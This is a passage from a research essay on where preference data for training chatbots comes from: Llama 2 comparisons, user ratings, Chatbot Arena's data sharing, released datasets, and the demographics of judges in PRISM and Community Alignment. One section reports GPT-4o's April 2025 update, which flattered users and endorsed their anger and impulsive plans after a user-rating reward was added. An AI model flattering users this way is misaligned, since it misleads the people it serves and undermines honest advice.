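Meta reported collecting far more comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, about 1.4 million. Each annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and rated how much better the chosen one was on a four-step scale. Meta then trained its reward model to score the two answers further apart when the annotator's preference was strong. It did not say how many annotators it hired or who they were. Skywork's pool of public data, gathered two years later, contained fewer human-labelled pairs than Meta had collected for Llama 2 alone.

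Meta still used forum votes for Llama 2. It began training its reward models on open datasets while it collected its own comparisons. The Llama 2 paper lists about 1.5 million comparisons from these datasets, including SHP and over a million pairs from Stack Exchange.

Companies have since disclosed less. Meta said it had collected more data for Llama 3, without giving a number, and that models had generated most of its training data. Google and Alibaba have described comparisons by human raters but have not said how many they collected or from whom. Anthropic says it works with several "data work platforms", which manage the annotators. Chalkidis found that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic no longer explained whether or how they used human comparisons.

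Commercial secrecy may explain this silence, but Chalkidis also points to companies' growing use of feedback from models and their shift in focus towards reasoning. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has stopped buying human comparisons or only stopped reporting them. Llama 2's figure therefore shows what one company did in 2023 but is a poor basis for guessing what any company holds now.

### Ratings from chatbot users

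Chatbot users give feedback when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also give it unintentionally when they rephrase a question, ask for another answer or copy a reply. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same question and asks the user to pick one. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) consider what a company can learn from these choices. Users know what they wanted better than any hired annotator. But they have no reason to choose carefully, and the company can't test them with planted questions because users write the questions themselves.

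Cai and Li propose having two different models write the answers, so that attentive users will tend to prefer the stronger model while careless ones choose at random. If a fraction $p$ of people would prefer the stronger model's answer, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$P(\text{stronger model's answer}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.7. A fully attentive user ($\eta = 1$) chooses the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, a user with $\eta = 0.5$ chooses it 60% of the time, and a user who clicks at random chooses it 50% of the time. Once a user has made enough choices, the company can estimate their $\eta$ and discard their labels if it is low.

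This filter can misclassify users with unusual taste as careless. Someone who reads every answer closely but prefers the weaker model's style half the time looks the same as someone who chooses at random. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that all attentive users would favour the stronger model equally often, and they suggest grouping users where this doesn't hold. Their method is an academic proposal, and no company has said whether it uses a similar one. But any company that trains on user ratings has to decide which ratings to trust, and that decision can remove a minority's preferences before training begins.

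The companies have not published how many ratings they collect. If a company had a billion weekly users and one in a thousand made one comparison a week, it would collect a million comparisons a week and pass Llama 2's total in about ten days.

In 2025 Anthropic and Google expanded the user data they could learn from. Anthropic had not trained on consumers' chats by default. In August it asked users of its free and personal paid plans to choose by 8 October whether to allow this, with the switch already set to yes. It keeps the chats of users who agree for up to five years, compared with 30 days for others. Google announced that from September it would use a sample of the files people upload to Gemini to improve its services, unless they turned the setting off. OpenAI already trained on consumers' chats unless they opted out. According to its help pages, if users rate an answer, the whole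 conversation may be used for training even if they have opted out.

These terms affect whose feedback the companies hold. They generally exclude business accounts by default, so a lawyer who uses a firm's account contributes less than a student with a free one. The feedback also overrepresents people who leave the settings alone. Only the companies know how many people have opted out, in which countries, and whether those people differ from everyone else.

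### How user ratings helped to make GPT-4o flatter people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

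An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, even though the preferences of the users and of the annotators behind the main reward are the same in both cases. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

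OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead with it. Chalkidis notes that OpenAI later reported training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic.

Forum votes are less likely to reward flattery. Most people who upvote an answer on Reddit did not ask the question, so they are not the ones being flattered. Chatbot users, however, often rate answers about their own work, plans or opinions. Outsiders could see that GPT-4o had started flattering users, but they needed OpenAI's explanation to learn that user ratings had played a part.

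### Forum votes under licence

Google and OpenAI have licences that cover Reddit's comment scores, so they can keep building preference pairs from recent votes after the public API closes. Neither has said whether it does. The best evidence that large developers find such votes useful is that Meta used them for Llama 2 and Anthropic used them for its early reward models, but both examples are old.

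A licence gives the buyer recent material, but the voters are the same mostly pseudonymous people whose earlier votes are in SHP. Unlike outsiders, licensees can compare this material with their own users' ratings.

### Who received Chatbot Arena's data?

Chatbot Arena is one of the few places where outsiders have been able to examine how much user feedback each company gets. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site ranks models by the results of these comparisons, which are known as battles. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project, was later renamed LMArena, and now belongs to a company called Arena.

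In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They combined Arena's published data, records from Cohere (an AI company that employs most of the team), and battles they collected from the site. They estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles that included its models.

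| Developers | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All developers of closed models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of Arena's data, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of battles, while the start-up Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Companies also tested unreleased versions under false names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and none from a university. When Cohere entered three versions of a model instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

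These figures measure access to prompts better than access to votes. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it, but visitors vote afterwards on Arena's site. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could request 20% of the battles involving those models, including the votes. Prompts are still valuable because they show what Arena's visitors ask. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

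To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena battles. They compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data raised the model's win rate on Arena-style prompts without improving its general knowledge.

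Arena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected, fairly, that the gain was measured on Arena-Hard, a fixed test scored by a model with no human votes, although rankings on that test had closely tracked those on the site. Arena said all developers could test as many versions as they wished, capacity permitting. It also said it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

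LMArena also put the share of open models at 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to its critics. The figures differ mostly because the lower one counts only fully open-source models; adding the open-weight models in the table gives 38.6%. In its reply, LMArena did not challenge the estimates for OpenAI and Google. Cohere has a commercial interest in the dispute, but LMArena's reply did not overturn the main finding that a few large companies received most of the data. LMArena promised to state in its policy that every developer may test several versions, to mark retired models clearly and to label some scores as provisional, but none of these changes gives outsiders more data.

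### What Arena releases in 2026

Arena publishes only part of the data it collects. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that Arena periodically shares portions of its data with the community and gives conversation data to companies testing unreleased models, to help them improve those models. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both practices. In its answers to users' questions, Arena says it removes identifying details before sharing conversations.

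LMArena's large July 2025 release contains 140,000 text conversations with votes, collected between April and July that year. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, also from LMArena, lists the main fields: the prompt, both answers, the winner, tags for the type of task and an identifier that links votes from one session. None of these fields describes the voter. In April 2026, Arena released the full history of its leaderboards, which contains models' scores over time but no individual votes or conversations. Its list of announcements up to mid-November 2026 includes no newer set of text votes.

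Arena itself now uses a much larger private stock of feedback. In February 2026, it launched a service that uses more than 5 million votes to send each prompt to the most suitable model. The 140,000 released conversations amount to less than 3% of that number. In October, Arena announced that it had used 5 million votes to train image generators. By June, its text-to-image comparison alone had collected 5,367,560 votes, according to Arena (2026).

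Arena's human votes also let it answer research questions that others can't. In September 2026 it reported that model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. This finding matters for synthetic preference data, but outside researchers need recent human votes to run a similar test on recent models.

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) argued that Arena should release all its data so that every developer could learn from it. In response to wider criticism, Arena's organisers said that access to the data helps developers serve millions of people's preferences, and that it is not necessarily unfair if one company collects more. Their argument for sharing the data with companies seems an equally good reason to share it with everybody else. Privacy is a better reason for caution, but not a decisive one, because a chatbot arena run by the French government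 publishes its votes under an open licence and leaves out conversations in which it detects personal data.

### What companies have released

AI companies have published some preference data from paid or recruited participants. Before InstructGPT, OpenAI released one set comparing summaries, many of Reddit posts, and another comparing long answers to questions. Anthropic's HH-RLHF followed in 2022. Of the six model families that Chalkidis surveyed, only Claude's developer published comparisons from the work described. Those comparisons cover replies by models that predate Claude's public release, so readers can learn little from them about what Anthropic collects today.

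NVIDIA has released three generations of its HelpSteer dataset under a licence that allows commercial use. In the first two, annotators rated each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These ratings give researchers more information than a preference between answers would. Chalkidis cautions that nobody knows how closely such datasets resemble the data behind the leading models.

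OpenAI's most recent release, published in August 2025, comes from a public consultation. About 1,000 people from several countries ranked four answers to each prompt on a contested subject and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages. The data includes background information about the participants, which is rare. Meta released a larger international dataset, Community Alignment, in the same year.

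| Company | Release | Contents | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summaries and long answers (2020 to 2021) | About 179,000 and 17,000 comparisons | Hired annotators |
| Anthropic | HH-RLHF (2022) | About 160,000 comparisons | Hired annotators |
| NVIDIA | HelpSteer (2023) | About 37,000 rated answers | Hired annotators |
| NVIDIA | HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 21,000 rated answers, 7,000 comparisons | Hired annotators |
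| NVIDIA | HelpSteer3 (2025) | About 40,000 comparisons | Hired annotators |
| OpenAI | Public input on model behaviour (2025) | Rankings for about 1,000 prompts | About 1,000 recruited members of the public |

None of these datasets contains the ratings people give while using a commercial chatbot. Researchers can therefore use them to study how paid annotators judged answers, but not to study the kind of user feedback that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

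### A broader public that outsiders cannot examine

The feedback companies collect privately from chatbot users may well come from more kinds of people than forum votes did. Over a billion people use chatbots, including many who would never post on Reddit or Stack Exchange. They ask about their own problems in their own languages, and are often the best judges of whether an answer helped. If companies train on these judgments, the move away from forums could have made the leading models responsive to a wider public, even as open datasets came to rely less on human judgments.

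The people whose judgments shape a chatbot may not be representative of its users. If half of the users rate answers ten times as often as the other half, they supply about 91% of the ratings. The company may also filter the ratings, weight them and combine them with the judgments of a small group of annotators. It can compare the result with what it knows about its users, but outsiders can't check any of these steps.

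How much this matters depends on what the judgments are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' views to new cases, as OpenAI's contractors largely did in 2022, and then their backgrounds matter less than the company's instructions. They may provide evidence, either about facts, which calls for expertise, or about what a community thinks, which calls for a representative sample or people who know the community well. Or they may have some authority over how a model behaves, as representatives of the public. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative group, and probably a developer that has agreed to be bound by the group's decisions.

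User ratings are good evidence of what the users who submit them like. They do not give the public any authority over the model, because users choose whether to rate answers and the company can ignore their ratings, as OpenAI rightly did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. No company has published the evidence needed to claim that a model reflects the preferences of a billion people.

Forum votes came from a narrower group than AI companies' feedback does, but researchers could see how narrow it was. They could measure Reddit's bias towards early comments, debate whether voters copied one another and exclude subreddits they distrusted. Privacy is a sound reason for companies to withhold users' chats, but they could still publish the number of ratings from each country and language, the rules for discarding ratings and the weight ratings carry in training without revealing any conversations.

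## Whose preferences do the open datasets record?

Most open preference data doesn't show whose preferences it records. Reddit and Stack Exchange publish vote totals without the voters' names or backgrounds, and most datasets built by paid annotators or volunteers leave out the judges' gender, age and education. Two newer datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, describe the people behind each judgment. Both draw on people from many countries, but these people are unusually well educated. PRISM has nearly as many women as men, while Community Alignment has a smaller share of women. Both datasets are small compared with the synthetic preference data that now dominates, so the human judges in open data may be getting more varied while their judgments make up less of it.

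### What is known about the judges

In the United States, Reddit use varies much more by age and education than by gender. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 American adults in the first half of 2026 and found that 27% of men and 23% of women use the site. If there are about as many men as women in the population, men make up 54% of Reddit's adult American users. The site is used by 40% of adults under 30 but 6% of those aged 65 or over, and by 36% of college graduates but 12% of people whose education ended at high school. It is also used by 32% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans.

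Reddit's audience has also grown. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 26% of American adults use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, although Pew changed its survey method in between. SHP contains only posts from before 2023, so the people who voted on them differ somewhat from the users a current survey would describe.

The best source for Stack Overflow is its annual developer survey, which drew more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries in 2025 (Stack Overflow, 2026). The survey last asked about gender in 2022, when about 92% of respondents were men. Respondents choose to take part, and a note in Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that they may not represent developers worldwide.

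The annotators for Anthropic's HH-RLHF were based in the US, and 68% of them were White. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 28 of the 115 annotators made most of the judgments. OpenAssistant, a 2023 project in which volunteers wrote and ranked chatbot conversations, surveyed its contributors. About 89% of respondents were men, and the median age was 26.

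In the table below, the Reddit row gives the share of each group that uses Reddit, and the other rows describe each group's make-up.

| Population | Gender | Age | Country | Language | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users (2026) | 27% of men, 23% of women | 40% of under-30s, 6% of those 65 or over | US only | Not reported | 36% of college graduates, 12% with high school or less |
| Stack Overflow survey respondents | About 92% men (2022) | Mostly under 45 | 177 countries (2025) | Survey in English | About two-thirds have a degree |
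| Voters behind the forum datasets | Never recorded | Never recorded | Never recorded | Mostly English posts | Never recorded |
| HH-RLHF annotators | Not in the dataset | Not in the dataset | US (68% White) | English | Not in the dataset |
| OpenAssistant volunteers | About 89% men | Median 26 | Not in the dataset | Mostly English and Spanish | Not in the dataset |
| Chatbot Arena voters | Not in the dataset | Not in the dataset | Not in the dataset | That of the prompt | Not in the dataset |
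| PRISM participants | Roughly balanced | 25 to 34 is the largest group | Born in 75 countries | English | Skews educated |
| HelpSteer3 annotators | Not in the dataset | Not in the dataset | Not in the dataset | English and several others | Not in the dataset |
| Community Alignment annotators | 59% men, 38% women | 56% under 35, 8% aged 55 or over | India 33%, Brazil 20%, US 19%, Italy 15%, France 14% | 66% of comparisons not in English | 78% finished higher education |

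The Community Alignment row combines the five national samples in proportion to their size.

### Users, voters and the people in a sample

SHP records the preferences of people who voted in the sampled Reddit threads, so even a perfect survey of Reddit's users would not describe them. Most daily visitors are logged out and cannot vote, and many account holders read without voting. The sampled threads were mostly popular ones in 18 subreddits.

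Each of these steps can change the mix. Suppose a site has 1,000 users, of whom 540 (54%) are men and 460 are women. If half of the men and 30% of the women vote, there are 270 male voters and 138 female voters, so 66% of voters are men. A dataset builder then samples an engineering forum that attracts 20% of the male voters and 5% of the female voters. The votes of about 54 men and 7 women decide the pairs, and the male share rises to 89%. If the builder instead samples a cooking forum that attracts 5% of the male voters and 20% of the female voters, about 14 men and 28 women decide the pairs, and the male share is 33%.

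The choice of forums can affect whose preferences a dataset records more than the overall mix of people on the site does. In SHP, askengineers supplies 16% of the pairs and asksocialscience less than 1%. Frequent voters also have more influence than occasional ones, and nobody outside Reddit can tell what share of the votes they cast.

Better access to posts would not solve this, because the public data shows who wrote a comment but not who voted on it. A researcher who studied the writers would still have to guess about the voters, and Reddit's ban on inferring users' sensitive traits rules out some of the research on writers too. Stack Overflow's survey describes programmers, but the pairs in SHP-2 also come from Stack Exchange sites for academics and dozens of other groups.

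### More balanced people, fewer human judgments

Another set of assumed numbers shows how replacing forum votes can alter a dataset. At first, forum votes decide 60% of its pairs, hired annotators 20% and models 20%. Men cast 60% of the forum votes and make half of the annotators' judgments. Later, the shares are 10% from forums, 20% from annotators and 70% from models. If $f$ is the forum share and $a$ the annotators' share,

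$$\text{male share of human judgments} = \frac{0.6f + 0.5a}{f + a}$$

This gives 0.46/0.80, or 57.5%, before the change and 0.16/0.30, or 53.3%, after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of all judgments | 80% | 30% |
| Men's share of human judgments | 57.5% | 53.3% |
| Women's share of human judgments | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| Women's share of all judgments | 34% | 14% |

The builder could truthfully advertise the second version as better balanced, because women supply a larger share of the human judgments. But their share of the whole dataset has fallen by more than half.

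The assumed 60% lies between Pew's figure for American Reddit users and the figure from Stack Overflow's survey. If 92% of forum voters were men, the male share of human judgments would fall from 81.5% to 64%. The share would fall whenever forum voters are more male than annotators, but the size of the drop depends on the proportion of voters who are men, which nobody collected. The drop also depends on the builder removing forum pairs. If the builder kept them all and added model-judged ones, humans would account for a smaller share of all judgments, but the male share of human judgments would not change.

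Real collections can be further along than the second column. In Skywork's pool, people had labelled at most about 2.5% of the pairs.

No published study appears to have measured the demographics of open preference data before and after the restrictions. To do so, researchers would need to know who voted on Reddit and Stack Exchange before 2023, and it is too late to ask most of those voters. Researchers could survey volunteers about their past voting, but the people who reply may differ from those who have left the sites. Claims that open data has become more or less representative of the public therefore rest on comparisons like those in the table above, where different teams counted the groups in different ways.

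### What PRISM found when it recorded everyone

PRISM is the most detailed study of how people's backgrounds relate to their judgments of chatbots. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They matched the British and American samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. They also ran 33 other national studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate the data.

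Participants first described their background and what they wanted from an AI system. They were then asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidance on what a good answer looked like. The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation. The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links every rating to a pseudonymous profile.

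Participants' backgrounds affected what they talked about. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. After controlling for conversation type, the team found that 11% of the links it tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. But people with different backgrounds also asked the same things. In one cluster of prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and their ratings still differed.

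The models' ranking in PRISM depended on which participants the team counted. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only American participants counted, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, even though the team analysed both datasets with the same method. PRISM's more varied participants may explain part of that gap, but they also talked about different things. Chatbot Arena's visitors bring many coding tasks, while the PRISM team steered participants towards values and controversy.

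Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a small group picks a model for everybody. They drew groups from the American sample, found each group's favourite model and checked how other participants had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others disliked. Models chosen by groups of 100 men suited the wider sample less well than those chosen by groups of 100 people drawn from all of it. However, models chosen by groups of 100 White participants seemed to suit the population at large better on average than those chosen by representative groups, though they left non-White participants worse off.

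No model was the top choice of a majority. People rated the most popular model in the American sample highest 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. A more representative sample can help a developer find the least unpopular compromise, but it can't resolve the disagreement between people.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) classifies the 1,500 short texts in which participants described how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common value, appearing in 49% of the texts, and no other value appeared in as many as 25%. But participants meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side presented so that they could decide, and a few wanted unpopular claims that they believed others were suppressing. When comparing responses, they could therefore make opposite choices and all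 say they had picked the truthful one.

Participants disagreed on other matters. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% objected. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% asked for them and 23% rejected them, often as censorship. These percentages are approximate, since two people who coded the same sample of texts agreed only moderately. The answers were also brief and probably reflect whatever came to mind first.

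Everyone in PRISM speaks English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still leans White, Western and educated. The dataset is useful here mostly because its participant profiles let other researchers see the skew and correct for part of it.

### People disagree more than models do

Even a varied group of judges can express preferences only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, studied this problem before they built Community Alignment.

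The researchers began by surveying 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov matched each national sample to the population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a difficult conversation. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose among four answers to each. Three answers expressed different values, and the fourth was the standard reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

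Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, including religion, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put physical and economic security first, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Participants scored 1 for choosing the answer at the secular or self-expression end, 0.5 for a balanced answer, and 0 for the answer at the traditional or survival end. Each participant's position is the average of these scores.

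In all five countries, people's preferences varied widely around a nearly balanced centre. They differed much less between countries than within them. A sample that included Americans of every kind could therefore have revealed much of the disagreement on these prompts. Nationality is a poor proxy for values here, though adding countries matters for other reasons, such as language.

The 21 models were far more alike. They gave free-form answers to the same prompts, 20 times each, and GPT-4o classified the answers. In English, almost all of the models' average scores fell in the quarter of the chart that combines secular values with self-expression. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

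Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with 41% of human preferences. They calculated this figure by taking the lowest score that any model reached on each of two dimensions and finding the share of people who scored at least that high on both, not by counting matching choices. The measure can overstate alignment because it counts a person far more secular than any model as aligned. It may also exaggerate the spread among people, because each person's position is based on about 14 choices across the two dimensions and each model's on hundreds of answers, so chance affects people's scores more. But chance does not explain the more important finding, that the models all fall on one side of the human average.

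### How similar answers hide disagreement

Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators want the religious reply and 60 the secular one. If a model writes two secular replies, one warm and one cold, all 100 may pick the warm one. The dataset then shows perfect agreement. A reward model trained on it learns to score warm replies higher but learns nothing about the annotators' disagreement over religion, however carefully the builder recruited them.

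This happens often with the usual method, in which a model writes each answer separately and random variation makes the answers differ. Across the survey's prompts, only 15% of sets of four contained an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Raising the randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values. Zhang and colleagues found too little variation in values to learn from even in PRISM, whose answers came from 21 models. UltraFeedback's mixture of models may have the same weakness.

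In negatively correlated sampling, having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely, so the answers differ more. The researchers did this just by asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

A rough calculation shows how much work this saves. If each separately written answer has a chance $p$ of being traditional, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is

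$$1 - (1-p)^4$$

This equals 15% when $p$ is about 4%. At that rate, a builder would need about 23 separate answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, which is more than annotators would want to compare. The real chance varies by prompt and model, so the figure is only a rough guide.

To see whether the variety helps training, the team prepared three versions of PRISM's data. One had answers that Llama 3.3 wrote separately, one had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one had Llama answers written with negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o chose whichever answer better fitted a given value, and the researchers trained models on those choices. GPT-4o then compared each trained model with the original, so 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation after an initial round of training on the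 preferred answers:

| Value to learn | Separate answers, one model | Separate answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Variety within each set helped much more than variety among the models that wrote the answers. Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate this gain when they say it held across all the methods they tried. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B a few examples in its prompt instead of training it, negatively correlated answers did worse than the 21 models' answers for survival values, scoring 43% against 49%. The same judge labelled the data and marked the results, which is a fair way to test whether a preference can be learned but doesn't show that people who hold these values would like the trained model.

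The method is also limited because the model that writes the answers determines the range of values they express. If it writes a thin or stereotyped version of what a religious person would say, religious annotators will have to choose between that and a secular reply.

### Who took part in Community Alignment

Community Alignment applies this method with human judges. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries, a separate group from the 15,000 survey respondents. The annotators worked in two rounds in 2025 and earned $28 to $90 an hour. In the opening turn, they chose among three deliberately varied answers and one standard one. In later turns, they wrote their own messages and chose among four varied answers. They were instructed to give their personal opinion and ignore what the company might value.

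In Community Alignment, at least 10 people judged the same answers for 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differed. HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether judgments differ because people disagree or because the prompts differ. Community Alignment's annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

Even Meta had trouble recruiting a balanced group. It aimed to match each country's generative AI users, who in most places are younger and more educated than the general population. Men made up 69% of the Indian annotators. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All annotators had to read instructions and write explanations in English, so the Hindi and Portuguese comparisons leave out people who speak only those languages. Meta ran a second recruitment round aimed at missing groups, then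 selected 2,215 annotators who roughly match their countries on age, gender and ethnicity.

Balancing the subset on these three traits left it uneven in politics and education. Among all the American annotators, 33% called themselves left-leaning and 17% right-leaning, compared with 34% and 15% in the balanced American subset, so the political gap grew slightly. The share who had finished higher education barely changed, from 77% to 76%. American Reddit users also lean towards graduates and Democrats, so the new annotators may resemble the forum voters they replaced more closely in education and politics than the gender figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

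Community Alignment's smaller size is a further obstacle. Each time an annotator chooses one answer from four, the choice produces three preference pairs, so the dataset yields about 700,000 pairs, compared with 4.8 million in SHP-2. If a builder combined the two without weighting them, 87% of the pairs would come from forums, and adding synthetic data would shrink the new annotators' share further.

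### When does it matter who the judges are?

An unrepresentative dataset is not always defective, because annotators can have different roles, which call for different people. Coyne distinguishes three: extension, evidence and authority.

A developer that uses annotators only to extend its own views to new cases wants people who think as it does, so a lack of balance among them is not a flaw. OpenAI's screening of its InstructGPT contractors suited this purpose because it favoured people who agreed with the company's researchers at least 75% of the time. The same screening would ruin a study of public opinion because it removes the people whose answers would be most informative.

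If the judgments are evidence about facts, expertise matters more than demographic balance. Stack Overflow's voters don't represent humanity well, but they are quite good at judging whether a piece of code works, and better at it than a survey sample matched to the census would be. Anthropic mostly treated HH-RLHF's annotators as a source of evidence too. It let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but the evidence about what counts as harmful is weak because 28 people did most of the work.

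Gathering evidence about harm requires a wide range of people, which a proportional sample may not provide. Coyne draws on the argument that people in a particular situation often notice harms that outsiders miss. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about five from a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, too few to learn much from. A builder who cares about harm to that group should recruit more of its members than a proportional sample would include.

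Evidence about what a community likes requires a representative sample of that community. Forum votes can provide one on a small scale. For example, the voters in askculinary are arguably the right people to ask what askculinary's readers want from an answer. Using their votes becomes a problem when a developer is deciding how a chatbot should speak to everyone. PRISM and Community Alignment are better suited to that wider purpose, though their samples also have limits.

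A builder who wants this kind of evidence also has to record how annotators disagree. Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is then a bad test of quality, and that a percentage is better than a majority vote. In the example about loss, a majority label would record only that more people preferred the secular reply, whereas a percentage would also show that 40 people preferred the other one. Even then, the finished chatbot may not reflect the minority's preference. A reward model that has learned the 60% preference exactly gives the secular reply a score 0.41 higher, and RLHF pushes the language model towards the higher score every time. To serve the other 40 people, a developer would have to adapt the model to its users or train it to offer more than one kind of reply.

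Authority requires the most, because it probably takes the developer's consent as well as a representative group. None of the open datasets comes with that consent. Community Alignment's annotators told Meta what they liked, but nothing obliges Meta or anyone else to act on it. A company that screened annotators for agreement with its own staff could not honestly present the annotators' choices as the public's.

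Model judges are hard to place in this scheme because their choices mix the builder's instructions with habits learned from other people's text. Coyne describes a variation in which a representative group writes the principles and a model applies them, so the model extends the public's judgment instead of the company's. This could give a broad public some influence over millions of synthetic pairs at little cost. However, the group would have to settle what its principles mean. If half of its members ask for truthful answers, as half of PRISM's participants did, but disagree about what makes an answer truthful, the model's choices will determine which view is applied.

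## Which subjects and kinds of answer have gained or lost ground?

Newer open preference datasets contain far more mathematics and coding than the early Reddit data, and almost certainly a smaller share of cooking, law and workplace questions. The size of this shift in subjects is unknown because no published study appears to have classified the old and new datasets by the same subject categories. The change in who writes the answers is much clearer. People wrote every answer in SHP, while models write nearly all the answers in newer datasets. Humour, dissent and the norms of small communities may also have become less common, but the evidence for that is indirect.

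### Subjects in the Reddit data

SHP is easy to sort by subject because each pair comes from one of 18 subreddits. By Stanford's counts, a quarter of the pairs are about food.

| Subject | Subreddits | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and baking | askculinary, askbaking | 98,014 | 25.4% |
| Engineering | askengineers | 62,888 | 16.3% |
| Law, work, health, pets and cars | legaladvice, askhr, askdocs, askvet, askcarguys | 47,034 | 12.2% |
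| Science and simple explanations | explainlikeimfive, askscience, askphysics | 45,228 | 11.7% |
| Debate | changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| Academic life | askacademia | 35,253 | 9.1% |
| Fictional worlds | asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| Philosophy, anthropology, history and social science | askphilosophy, askanthropology, askhistorians, asksocialscience | 22,555 | 5.8% |

These shares don't show what Reddit's users discuss overall. The builders chose the subreddits, and those with longer threads count for more because a thread with five comments can form at most ten pairs, while one with 50 can form up to 1,225.

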